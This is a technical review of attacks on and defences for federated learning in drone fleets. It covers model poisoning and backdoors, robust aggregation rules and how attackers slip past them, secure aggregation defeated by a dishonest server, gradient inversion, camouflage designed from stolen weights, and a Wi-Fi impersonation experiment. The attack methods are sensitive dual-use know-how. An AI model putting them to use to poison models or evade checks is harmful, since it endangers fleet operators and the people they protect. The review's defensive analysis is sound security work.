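Researchers have published few measurements of poisoning in drone fleets, and most come from simulations on standard datasets. The swarm study *TASER* simulated 200 participants, 40 of them malicious, and picked ten at random each round. A fixed trigger appeared in 30 per cent of each attacker's data. The images were handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 photographs, not aerial images. With the paper's defence, the backdoor worked less than 20 per cent of the time. The paper shows the results without the defence only in graphs.

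Drawing ten of 200 participants at random resembles a phone network more than a swarm without a server. In a real swarm without a server, a compromised drone would keep sending its changes to the same few neighbours, and the damage would depend on its position.

*Federated Learning and Lightweight Blockchain for Resilient UAV Communication*, by Ajakwe and Kim, presents a defence against both poisoned contributions and false satellite-navigation signals. They trained a model on 158,170 samples of genuine and faked signals. Their method identified 81.5 per cent correctly, compared with 52.5 per cent for federated averaging. This comparison included no poisoned participants, so the 29-point gap shows the difference between two ways of training on uneven data, not the harm done by poisoning.

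*Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, a master's thesis from the University of Missouri system, came closer to real conditions by using AERPAW, a testbed for wireless experiments with drones. It tested wrong labels and added noise in the training data. With a defence, accuracy under attack reached 91.1 per cent, although processor use rose by up to 233 per cent when the drones were active. The thesis is under embargo until December 2026, and its public abstract doesn't give the size of the fleet, the share of attackers or the accuracy without a defence. Without that last figure, it is impossible to tell how much harm the poisoning did.

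None of these studies documents a poisoned model in an operational drone fleet. That isn't strong evidence of safety, because few fleets are known to use federated learning, and an operator might mistake a successful backdoor for an ordinary missed detection.

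## Can poisoned contributions be filtered out?

The server can filter out some poisoned contributions through robust aggregation, which replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits how far any one contribution can move the result. These rules are good at stopping crude sabotage. They work less well against an attacker who imitates honest drones, and they can discard an honest contribution from the only drone that has seen something new.

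### Five drones, one of them compromised

Suppose five drones with equal amounts of data each send a change to the same weight. Four honest drones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a compromised one sends 20. The plain average is 4.8, more than four times the largest honest change.

The median, the middle value when the server sorts all five, is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent 20 million. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03. This removes the attacker's 20 but also an honest 0.9. For a real model, the server repeats the calculation for every weight.

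Norm clipping limits each contribution's overall size, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the norm is over the limit, the server shrinks every number in the contribution by the same factor to bring the norm down to the limit. With a limit of 2, the attacker's 20 becomes 2 and the average is 1.2. Clipping directly counters model replacement, which relies on a scaled-up contribution.

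Krum compares whole contributions with each other. To withstand *f* attackers among *n* contributors, it scores each contribution by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the contribution with the lowest score. For example, if the five contributions are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20, and *f* = 1, Krum uses the two nearest neighbours. Both contributions of 1.0 score 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and 20 scores about 718, so Krum chooses 1.0. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Robust Training Method for Defending Model Poisoning Attacks*, point out that relying on a single contribution can bias the model. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring contributions.

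The server can also test each contribution on a small set of trusted, labelled images. It applies the contribution to a copy of the model and discards it if the error on those images increases. Suppose the error is (change − 1)², so leaving the weight unchanged gives an error of 1. A change of 0.9 reduces the error to 0.01, while a change of 20 raises it to 361. The server discards the change of 20 and keeps the four honest contributions, which average 1.0.

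| Rule | Result with the attacker's 20 | Result with an honest 3.0 instead | Attackers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.8 | 1.4 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 | As many as it drops from each end |
| Norm clipping (limit 2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | No fixed number, but each one adds to the harm |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | *f*, if there are at least 2*f* + 3 contributions |
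| Scoring on trusted images | 1.0 | 1.0 | Any number, if the images cover the right conditions |

Krum's requirement is harder to meet in a hierarchical fleet. A server that receives contributions directly from twenty drones can tolerate eight attackers, but a lead drone that combines only four contributions can't tolerate any.

### An honest drone that looks like an attacker

The third column of the table replaces the attacker with an honest drone, the only one that has flown over snow. It sends 3.0 because its images require a bigger change. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the same results as they did with the attacker, so the central model learns nothing about snow. Clipping also gives the same result, but it lets part of the drone's contribution through.

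This conflict between robustness and uneven data is the main difficulty with filtering, because the server can't tell from the numbers alone whether an unusual contribution reflects sabotage or snow. Trusted images don't solve the problem unless some of them show snow. In the example, the snow drone's honest contribution of 3.0 raises the error on the trusted images from 1 to 4, so the server discards it. But an operator with plenty of labelled snow images would have less need for that drone's contribution.

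Taking the median can exclude the updates of even a fairly large minority of drones. If three drones over farmland propose no change to a weight and two over snow propose a change of 1.0, the average change is 0.4 but the median is 0. More training rounds won't help as long as most of the drones still propose no change.

The server could compare snow drones only with other snow drones. Krum would then need five of them to withstand one attacker, and the server would have nothing to compare a lone snow drone with. It might be safer to set the unusual contribution aside until a person has looked at the drone's footage.

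Chen, Zhai and colleagues measured how uneven data affects several defences, including their own method, FedULite. They simulated 100 participants training a model to read handwritten digits and picked ten per round. The attackers split a backdoor's trigger into parts, and each trained the model on one part. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

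| Data | No defence | Multi-Krum | FL-Defender | FedULite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 99.1% (90.3%) | 6.9% (88.1%) | 87.5% (82.9%) | 4.3% (90.2%) |
| Uneven | 89.6% (87.2%) | 22.6% (82.0%) | 8.3% (79.7%) | 3.4% (88.5%) |
| Very uneven | 85.1% (85.6%) | 41.0% (80.9%) | 12.5% (79.1%) | 1.2% (82.3%) |

As the data became more uneven, Multi-Krum blocked less of the attack and reduced ordinary accuracy by more, from about two points to about five. According to the paper, such methods rely on honest contributions resembling each other. But FL-Defender, which checks the model's last layer for suspicious patterns, stopped the backdoor far better on uneven data than on nearly even data, although it had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the four defences in every row.

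### Attackers who stay within the normal range

An attacker who knows roughly what honest drones send can avoid standing out. In the first example, an attacker who sends 1.1 looks just like an honest drone. If the four honest contributions average 1.0, the attacker raises the overall average only to 1.02. But if it does this for 50 rounds and the honest drones' training doesn't correct the drift, the weight ends up 1.0 too high.

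Malicious contributions are harder to detect when the drones' data differs. If honest contributions range from 0.9 to 3.0, a malicious 3.0 is no longer unusual. A server that loosens its filter to keep the snow drone's contribution also accepts similar contributions from an attacker.

Having many weights in the model also helps the attacker. Suppose honest contributions to a model with 3 million weights typically differ from the average by 0.01 in each weight, which puts them at an overall distance of 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17. A contribution that differs from the average by 1.0 in just 300 weights, and matches it in the rest, is the same distance away. A rule based only on overall distance would treat the two alike, even though the second changes some weights by 100 times the normal amount. Checking each weight separately would catch this, but the attacker could spread the change over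 more weights.

*TASER*, the study of drone swarms without a server, describes two ways attackers hide a backdoor. Some put it in weights that honest training rarely changes, so later rounds are less likely to overwrite it. Others design the trigger so that learning the backdoor moves the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the real task.

In its tests against attackers of this kind, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on a form of median were largely ineffective. Sometimes the backdoor worked more often with one of these rules than with no defence, because the rule classified attackers as honest participants. For example, an attacker has a fifth of the influence in a plain average of five contributions. Krum keeps only the contribution closest to the others, so if that is the attacker's, it becomes the whole update.

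### Defences designed for drones

Filtering out poisoned contributions from drones is still an open problem. In 2026 the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society asked for proposals on five problems in aviation security, including federated learning that can withstand poisoning despite uneven data and limited bandwidth. The society planned to fund up to four projects, at no more than $25,000 each, with results due on 22 October 2026.

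An earlier attempt selects drones by reliability. Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data*, chose contributions in three steps:

1. The server leaves out drones that take unusually long to train.
2. It scores the rest by how reliably they have delivered on time, and prefers those with high scores.
3. It compares the directions of the contributions, groups similar ones and averages only the largest group.

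The last step assumes that attackers make up less than half of the participants. The team simulated 50 drones, up to a third of them malicious, training on handwritten digits and small photographs. Some attackers labelled 5s as 3s, and others added random noise to their contributions. With the defence, the model misread about 0.2 per cent of the 5s, compared with more than 2 per cent under the other methods tested. On the photographs, the failure rate for the targeted class rose to about 7 per cent when more than a tenth of the drones were malicious.

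Those tests leave out the hardest cases. The team made the data uneven in two ways but tested attacks only on the milder one. None of the attackers knew about the defence or tried to get around it. The server also needed only five drones in a round. If a third of the fleet were malicious and the server picked five drones at random, attackers would outnumber honest drones in about one round in five and could form the largest group. Cheriguene and colleagues criticise earlier methods for inevitably losing honest data when they discard small groups, but their own method discards small groups too.

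FedULite adds a defence on the participants' side. Each honest participant makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and trains its model to extract similar features from both. This training needs no labels, and its developers argue that it makes honest contributions more alike, so malicious ones are easier to spot. The server then drops contributions that point in a very different direction from the average.

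Next, the server counts how many of the remaining contributions raise each weight and how many lower it. If the majority is too small, the server applies the average change in reverse. For example, if the rule requires a margin of four and ten participants split six to four, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to their average. This is meant to undo changes that only a few attackers want, but it could also reverse a change that only the snow drone needs. The team found that reversals became more common as the data became more uneven, which suggests that disagreement among honest participants also triggers them.

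Chen, Zhai and colleagues tested FedULite on three image sets against four attacks, including model replacement. The backdoors worked 77 to 99 per cent of the time without a defence and 0.3 to 4.3 per cent of the time with FedULite. Ordinary accuracy fell by 4 and 6 points in two of the twelve comparisons, although the abstract says it fell by no more than 2 per cent, and it rose in several others. Training took about 7 per cent longer, measured on a desktop graphics card rather than a drone's processor.

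In another test of FedULite, attackers knew how similar to the average a contribution had to be and kept theirs within that limit. Their backdoors worked 3.6 to 6.7 per cent of the time. The test is useful, but the attackers did not also design their contributions to get past the count of raised and lowered weights. The paper also reports that FedULite stayed comparatively robust when up to 90 per cent of participants were malicious. This is hard to explain, because the attackers would then dominate the average that the filter uses for comparison.

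*TASER* analyses the frequencies within each contribution instead of looking for unusual contributions, since a drone without a server sees only its neighbours' contributions. It treats the long list of changes in a contribution as a signal and breaks it down into frequencies, using the same mathematics as JPEG image compression. Low frequencies describe slow variation along the list, and high frequencies describe rapid variation. In the experiments, attackers who imitated honest contributions left an unusual amount of energy in the middle frequencies.

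Each drone therefore ranks the frequencies by how strongly and consistently its own training uses them. It keeps the top 10 to 20 per cent and requests only those parts of its neighbours' contributions. In a test on small photographs, keeping 10 per cent cut the backdoor's success rate to about 15 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 per cent. Keeping 30 per cent left part of the backdoor in place, while keeping 5 per cent badly damaged the model.

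The pattern that TASER relies on may not hold for other networks, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and rearranging them changes the frequencies without changing what the model does. A drone that has never seen snow may not request the frequencies that carry what a neighbour has learned about it. The attackers in the tests did not know about TASER, and one who did could try to put the backdoor in frequencies that the drones would keep. The paper promises theoretical guarantees, but its main text contains no proof of them.

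| Defence | Simulation | Backdoor or mislabelling success with the defence | Tested against attackers who know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-based selection | 50 drones, up to 33% malicious | About 0.2% on digits, up to about 7% on photographs | No |
| FedULite | 100 participants, ten per round | 0.3–4.3% | Partly, with 3.6–6.7% success |
| TASER | 200 participants, 20% malicious | Below 20% | No |

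The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and datasets differ. None of the three defences was tested on aerial images or on flying drones.

### How secure aggregation hides a bad contribution

All these filters need to see individual contributions, which secure aggregation hides by giving the server only their total.

Suppose drones A, B and C have the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to send. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one drone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7.

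| Drone | Contribution | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +4 + 2 | 6.9 |
| B | 1.0 | −4 + 7 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.1 | −2 − 7 | −7.9 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 3.0 and an average of 1.0. It can learn nothing else from the three numbers it receives, as long as the masks come from a large enough range. Real systems do this for every weight, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock so that every masked value is equally likely.

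Suppose C is compromised and sends 20 instead of 1.1. After masking, the server receives 11.0 from C, which looks no more suspicious than the 6.9 from A. The total becomes 21.9 and the average 7.3. The server may detect that the average is implausible, but it can't identify which drone is responsible. If the attacker plants a backdoor while keeping the total normal, the server may not detect the attack at all.

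Masking also causes a problem when a drone drops out. If C agrees on its masks and then loses contact, the server receives 6.9 + 4.0 = 10.9, but A's and B's contributions add up to 1.9. The other 9 comes from the masks they share with C. The remaining drones have to help the server remove those masks, which takes extra messages over a link that may already be poor.

Chen, Zhai and colleagues state that FedULite doesn't work with standard secure aggregation. A paper attached to the IEEE AESS call recommends combining contribution checks with robust and secure aggregation, but doesn't explain how the server would check individual contributions that secure aggregation hides from it.

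### Trying to have both

One compromise is to use secure aggregation only within small groups, then apply a robust rule to the group totals. If twenty drones form five groups of four, the server can take the median of the five group averages. A single attacker can spoil its own group but not the others. But rejecting a bad group also discards the updates from its three honest drones. If the groups cover different terrain, their totals will also differ for legitimate reasons.

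Another approach is to limit what a drone can send. In the encrypted voting scheme described earlier, each device can vote only to raise or lower a weight, so it can't send a 20. But a lone snow drone loses every vote on which the others disagree with it. Each drone can also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its encrypted contribution is below a size limit without revealing the contribution. This enforces clipping on encrypted contributions, but it requires more computing and doesn't stop an attacker who stays below the limit.

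*Secure and Verifiable Edge-Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) combines encryption with protected hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its programs and data separate from the rest of the computer, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The design works as follows:

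1. Each drone trains its model, encrypts the result and signs it with its own secret key.
2. The protected part of the server checks all the signatures together. If the check fails, it repeatedly splits the batch in half to find the bad ones.
3. The ordinary part of the server adds up the encrypted contributions that passed.
4. The drones receive the encrypted result and decrypt it themselves.

The signatures show which drone sent each contribution and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether it is harmful. A compromised drone that still has its key can sign a poisoned contribution, and it will pass every check. The design does protect against a dishonest server, and it includes a way to check that every drone receives the same model.

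The paper nevertheless says that the signatures keep malicious drones from uploading poisoned contributions. It also assumes in one place that the drones are honest and in another that they may be malicious. One of its graphs shows accuracy barely falling when up to 30 per cent of participants are malicious. In the same test, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for a version with the protected hardware and signatures but no encryption. Encryption can't make a poisoned contribution less harmful, and the paper doesn't describe the malicious contributions it used, so this result is weak evidence of protection against poisoning.

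The overhead looks manageable, although the figures come from a simulation on a server cluster. Signing takes an estimated 12.8 milliseconds per drone, and checking 50 signatures together takes 9.4 milliseconds. The paper says the checking time doesn't grow with the number of drones, but the number of operations it lists does, and checking signatures together avoids only about half of the computationally heavy ones. A round with 50 drones transmits 514 million bits, which would take about eight and a half minutes over a shared 1-megabit-per-second link.

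The encryption may also have a weak point. The server can generally add up only numbers encrypted under the same key, so the drones presumably share a decryption key. An enemy who extracted that key from one drone could read any contributions intercepted from the others.

The same kind of hardware could inspect contributions if the server decrypted them inside the protected area and ran the median or Krum there. The operator would see only the result. This design avoids that, partly because protected memory is limited. The operator would also have to trust the chip's maker and accept the risk of attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing. A median run there would still reject the snow drone's 3.0. The operator could check that drone's footage only if the protected program revealed which drone had sent the value.

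## What can an attacker do with a captured, intercepted or disconnected drone?

Filtering and encryption protect the central model from what drones send. They do less to protect the drone itself, which can come down in enemy territory with its model, footage and login keys on board. An enemy can also capture a drone without shooting it down. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) mentions the reported capture of a military drone, which observers attributed to false navigation signals. Other attackers never touch the aircraft but intercept its model updates, or control the server or lead drone that receives them.

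### Turning a contribution back into a picture

In some networks, an attacker can recover a training image by division alone. Suppose every neuron in the first layer connects to every pixel, and one neuron responds to only one image in the batch. The slope of the error for each of that neuron's weights is then the corresponding pixel's value times some number *c*, and the slope for its bias, a constant the neuron adds, is *c*. If three pixels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and *c* is −0.4, the slopes are −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing each weight's slope by the bias's slope recovers the exact pixel values.

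When two images activate the same neuron, the division gives a blend of both. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) separates them by subtraction. If one neuron responds only to image A and another to both A and B, the attacker recovers A from the first neuron, works out what A added to the second, and subtracts it, which leaves B. Each recovered image can help recover others. The attack recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128 without altering the model. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker chose the weights.

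These results depend on a set-up that drone detectors rarely have. Each participant took one training step per contribution, and the test network had only two layers, the first with random starting weights. A detector normally begins with small filters that slide across the image, and in federated averaging a drone takes many training steps before sending its contribution.

Against an ordinary detector, the attacker usually has to guess the training images. Starting from random noise, a program calculates the contribution that "image" would have produced, compares it with the real contribution, and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this is harder with larger batches, higher-resolution images, deeper networks, better-trained models, several local training steps, or many images with the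 same label. In its mathematical analysis, the upper limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel count. Going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 therefore raises the limit sevenfold, as much as a batch 49 times larger would. The proof assumes a much simpler error surface than a real network has, but the experiments showed the same trend.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for drones in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, and believe they were the first to try reconstruction on object detectors. They attacked YOLOv8-nano, a detector small enough for a drone, and two larger ones, RetinaNet and DETR. They made the attacker's task easier by using one image per contribution, one training step and known labels. In ordinary training mode, all three attacks produced only noise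 or indistinct colour.

The team also checked whether a better search might have succeeded. At points on a path from noise to the true image, they compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. At least one random step matched the observed contribution better 97 per cent of the time for YOLOv8-nano, 88 per cent for RetinaNet and 91 per cent for DETR, so the contribution gave the search almost no guidance towards the image. YOLOv8-nano did leak a faint picture when the team switched it to prediction mode, which operators don't normally use for training. In that mode, the model rescales its internal values by fixed amounts instead of by statistics from the current image.

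Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout, which benefits from the result, but they have published their code so that others can check it. More importantly, they tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who start with a good idea of what the image looks like, as an enemy with its own aerial photographs of the area would.

Adapters save radio time by sending only a small correction to the model, but they don't reliably hide the training images. Guo and colleagues could reconstruct small images but not large ones from adapter updates. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) strengthened an existing attack on adapters in vision transformers, a type of image model. It reports that with four images per batch, the similarity between real and reconstructed images rose from 0.126 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller with batches of 16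 and 32.

A drone operator can therefore easily make reconstruction difficult by training on larger batches for several steps. The update can still leak less obvious information, such as labels, which Valadi and colleagues note are usually easy to recover when a contribution doesn't mix several examples of one class. An interceptor who can't reconstruct the photograph might still learn that the drone had been training on bridges.

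### A server that singles out one drone

Most of these attacks assume a server that follows the protocol and only inspects what it receives. A dishonest server can do more because it also chooses the model each drone trains. A compromised lead drone can do the same to the drones in its group.

Secure aggregation is supposed to stop the server from seeing any single contribution. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can defeat it without breaking the cryptography. The server sends the proper model to its target and a doctored one to every other drone. The doctored model produces a contribution of zero, whatever data it trains on, so the total equals the target's contribution however many drones take part. In the earlier example, drones A, B and C sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the server learned only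 the total, 3.0. If B and C receive the doctored model, the total is 0.9, which is A's contribution.

In another version, which is harder to notice, the server alters a tiny part of the target's model, perhaps two weights out of millions, so that those weights change only if the training images have a property the server chose. It makes the other drones send zero for those weights alone. The server can then tell from the total whether the target's images have that property, such as showing an airfield, while the rest of the training carries on normally.

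*Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, includes a remedy that adds no overhead. Each drone mixes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model it received into the random numbers that make its masks. The masks cancel as usual if all the drones have the same model, but otherwise the server gets a meaningless total. However, in a scattered fleet, a drone training on last week's release would also spoil the total, even if the server was honest.

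Drones can also inspect the model before training on it. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), each participant kept its model from the last round and compared it with the new one on its own data. A doctored model tends to have improbable patterns in its weights, make much larger errors on some images, or shrink the gradients to almost nothing. In simulations with 10 and 100 participants, the checks caught every attack. They raised few or no false alarms in most set-ups, but flagged 34 and 24 per cent of honest rounds in two of the ten-participant tests.

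The simulated attackers used published methods unchanged and did not try to evade the new checks. Carletti and colleagues also warn that a participant returning after an absence may see a large but legitimate change and raise a false alarm. A drone returning from a week out of contact would be in this position, and the check would stop it from training when it had the most new footage.

### What added noise costs a small fleet

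Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the combined result, however clever the attack. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

P(outcome in *S* with the drone) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome in *S* without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. With a small ε and a tiny δ, the result looks nearly the same whether or not a given drone took part. To achieve this, the server usually clips every contribution to a maximum size and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

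The noise has to hide one drone's contribution, so the amount needed doesn't depend on how many other drones there are. Averaging divides that noise by the number of drones, so more of it remains in a small fleet's average than in a large network's. The table assumes a detector with 3 million weights, contributions each clipped to an overall size of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to each weight in the total. It compares the overall size of the noise, after averaging, with the largest change the average could contain.

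| Participants in the round | Noise in each averaged weight | Noise compared with the largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 87 times as large |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.7 times as large |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.17 times as large |

Noise partly cancels over many rounds while consistent learning adds up, so 100 rounds would bring the first figure down to about 9. But each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. These figures don't directly predict accuracy, which also depends on the task and on how large an ε the operator accepts. They do suggest that noise with little effect on training across a phone network could ruin the training of a twenty-drone fleet. Sending fewer weights helps, since an adapter with 7 per cent of the weights cuts the ratio by almost three-quarters.

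An operator could instead aim to hide any single image, which takes much less noise because a drone may train on hundreds. This gives military footage only weak protection, because an attacker could still learn about a valley that appears in hundreds of frames from one flight.

### What stolen weights and footage give away

An attacker who captures a drone may be able to read its footage directly, without having to reconstruct it. Federated learning keeps the footage on the drone, which protects it from an attack on the central archive but exposes it to anyone who recovers the aircraft. A drone that only records could encrypt each frame with a public key and leave the private key at base, so that the footage couldn't be decrypted on board, but a drone that trains on its footage needs access to it in unencrypted form.

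The onboard model is useful to an enemy for longer than the footage. With the model's weights, engineers can test disguises on their own computers thousands of times a day and calculate which change to a vehicle would lower its score most. Suppose a toy detector scores a vehicle as 3 × (outline) + 1 × (colour) and reports anything above 2.5. A tank with an outline value of 0.8 and a colour value of 0.5 scores 2.9. An enemy who knows the weights can tell that changing the outline will lower the score three times as much as an equal change in colour. Repainting the tank to lower its colour value by 0.2 reduces the score only to 2.7, so the detector still reports it. Netting that lowers the outline value by 0.2 reduces the score to 2.3, and the detector misses the tank.

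All drones on the same release have the same weights, so they would all miss the tank if their cameras recorded the same values. In practice, distance, angle and light vary, so a disguise that works on a test image may fail from another direction, even against a drone with the same weights.

A disguise designed against one release may work less well against another. If retraining changes the formula to 2 × (outline) + 3 × (colour), the netted tank scores 2.7 and the model detects it again. Disguises designed against one model often fool others trained on similar data, but less reliably. Successive federated releases may be unusually vulnerable to the same disguise, because each is an adjustment of the one before and may keep some of its blind spots. In a cycle of repainting and retraining like the one over the striped Russian vehicles, stolen weights would let the side repainting its vehicles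 choose its next scheme faster.

Encrypting the model protects a drone that is switched off, if the key is stored elsewhere. To run the model, the processor needs the decrypted weights in its working memory, and a drone that must fly without a radio link needs the key on board at take-off. The crew can load the key at launch into memory that loses its contents without power. This protects the model from someone who finds the drone after it has lost power, but not necessarily from someone who reaches it while the battery is still connected.

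A trusted execution environment could hold the weights, although graphics processors are often outside the protected area. Even if the weights stayed secret, a captor who can still run the drone could hold pictures in front of its camera and record what it detects. This is slower than reading the weights, and an operator can slow it further by making the drone erase its keys after a crash or a missed check-in. A trigger that is too sensitive would also erase them after a hard landing.

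### The Newcastle experiment

The credentials on a captured drone let an attacker take the drone's place in the fleet. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, July 2026) reports a physical test of this by researchers at Newcastle University. They forced devices off a wireless network and then connected an impostor in place of one of them.

The experiments used small computers as stand-ins for drones. One set-up had ten Raspberry Pi boards as participants and a desktop computer as the server. The other had eight Nvidia Jetson boards, including one as the server. The participants spent ten rounds training a model on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in many of the poisoning studies. In the "even" runs, each participant had a random, equal share of the images. In the "uneven" runs, the number of images and the mix of classes varied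 between participants.

The team disconnected devices by exploiting a weakness in Wi-Fi. Devices obey management messages that tell them to leave the network, and a nearby transmitter can forge these messages unless the network authenticates them. On the Pi network, the team disconnected 20 per cent of the participants in round 5 and raised this to 80 per cent by round 8. On the Jetsons, they stopped at 60 per cent in round 7. The table shows accuracy after round 10.

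| Devices and data | No attack | With disconnections | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, even | 57.00% | 49.80% | 7.20 |
| Pi, uneven | 55.38% | 39.63% | 15.75 |
| Jetson, even | 73.40% | 71.10% | 2.30 |
| Jetson, uneven | 76.27% | 68.41% | 7.86 |

Uneven data at least doubled the losses on both kinds of hardware, which fits the earlier example of the lone snow drone. On the Pis, the gap with uneven data grew from 9.18 points in round 5 to 18.07 in round 8 and had only partly closed by round 10. The researchers attribute the Jetsons' smaller losses to faster processors, but the Jetsons also faced a shorter and milder attack.

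The smaller differences may be due to chance. Without an attack, the Jetsons did 2.87 points better on uneven data than on even data, the reverse of what one would expect. That gap is larger than the 2.30 points they lost under attack on even data. The team calls for repeated trials.

In another test on the Pis, Sabo and colleagues removed the two participants with the most images of particular classes. One held 2,811 images of one class, and the other 3,409 of another. Together they had 31 per cent of all the training data. Final accuracy fell by 3.61 points from a separate baseline of 56.09 per cent, and the model took seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50 per cent. They conclude that losing such "expert" participants does more harm than losing random ones with the same amount of data. They don't report a run that removed other participants with 31 per cent of the data, or the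 accuracy on the two affected classes, so the conclusion is plausible but untested.

### Fifty-eight seconds to replace a drone

For the impersonation, the team used five Pis as genuine participants and gave a sixth a copy of participant 2's secret key. The connections were encrypted, and each participant had to prove that it held its key. While the real participant 2 was online, the server refused the copy, because it allowed only one session per key. The team then disconnected the real one:

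1. In round 1, all five participants trained normally.
2. In round 2, participant 2 dropped out, and the server recorded an ordinary lost connection.
3. In round 3, the impostor logged in with the copied key. The server sent it the current model and let it help evaluate the result.
4. In rounds 4 and 5, the impostor trained and sent contributions, which the server averaged with the rest.

About 58 seconds passed between the disconnection and the successful login, and the server raised no alarm. The impostor gained a fifth of the places in the average, so it could do harm by sending poisoned updates. It also received the central model and would keep receiving new versions for as long as the key worked. An enemy who had studied an old version for blind spots could therefore update those findings with each new one.

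The team assumed the attacker already had the key and didn't test whether one could be extracted from a captured aircraft. The impostor also behaved well, so the test measured access, not damage. None of the devices flew, the photographs weren't aerial, training lasted only ten rounds, and the team left Wi-Fi's protection for management messages off. Sabo and colleagues argue that flight makes no difference to how a Wi-Fi device handles a forged message or how a server checks a key. Their argument is convincing for the impersonation. The disconnection results apply less well to military drones, whose radios often aren't Wi-Fi and which may be moving and far from the attacker.

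### Keeping an impostor out

The least demanding remedy is to turn on protected management frames, a Wi-Fi feature that authenticates the messages telling a device to disconnect. It adds no weight and needs very little computing, but Sabo and colleagues note that support is inconsistent on small development boards. It would have blocked the forged messages in Newcastle. An attacker can still jam the radio or wait for a drone's battery to run down, and then log in with the copied key.

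Preventing the key from being copied takes hardware. A security chip can hold the key and sign messages without revealing it, so an attacker has to take the chip to steal the drone's identity. Sabo and colleagues say that commercial swarms rarely carry specialised security hardware because of its demands on battery and computing power. This seems a weak objection to a simple key-holding chip, which typically weighs under a gram and draws far less power than the board that runs the detector. Refitting an existing fleet and registering every chip would probably be a bigger burden than the extra weight and power use. The chip doesn't help if an attacker captures the drone intact and uses the chip in place.

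Attestation addresses part of that problem. The server sends the drone a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with a measurement of the drone's startup software. A copied disk or altered training program should fail the check, and an old answer won't work because the number is new. But a captured drone that hasn't been modified would pass, and so would one filming a staged scene. Every legitimate software update also changes the measurement, so the server has to keep a list of acceptable versions, and a drone that missed several updates may be locked out.

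Revocation means cancelling a lost drone's key so that every server refuses it. Someone first has to decide that the drone is lost and not just late. The cancellation then has to reach every edge node, including any that are out of contact, and an attacker with the key can still log in at the nodes it hasn't reached. If keys instead expire automatically after a day, a stolen one soon becomes useless without anyone cancelling it, but a genuine drone that is out of contact for a week also returns without a valid key.

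A server can also quarantine returning drones, withholding new models and setting their contributions aside until someone has checked them. This closes the gap that the Newcastle impostor used, but it also excludes honest participants. If drones lost contact in every round as often as in the simulation by Ahmed Chaouch's team, and each then sat out the next five rounds, an average of about three drones out of twenty would be in quarantine at the lower speeds and five at the higher speeds. If those drones hold the rare data, quarantining them would cause the same kind of loss that the Newcastle team caused by removing its two data-rich participants.

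A quarantine is less disruptive when it ends at landing. A ground crew can confirm that the aircraft is there, inspect it for tampering and then give it a new key. An impostor connecting only by radio cannot pass those checks. Training at the ground station gives more protection, because the drone itself does not need permission to contribute updates. Its footage is transferred by cable, and the key that lets a site take part in training stays in a guarded building.

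## How is a new model delivered to the fleet without being tampered with?

A forged release would replace a drone's whole model, so the route from the build server to the aircraft needs its own protection. Fleets can get most of that protection from ordinary software update systems, which handle a model like any other file.

### One release from build server to drone

Take release 8 of a vehicle detector, the 6-megabyte model from the earlier examples. It could reach a drone like this:

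1. The build server converts the weights for the drone's processor. It packs them together with the files they depend on: the settings that resize and scale each camera image, the list of classes and the detection thresholds.
2. The server computes a hash of each file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.
3. It writes the hashes and file sizes into a short document, the metadata, with a version number and an expiry date.
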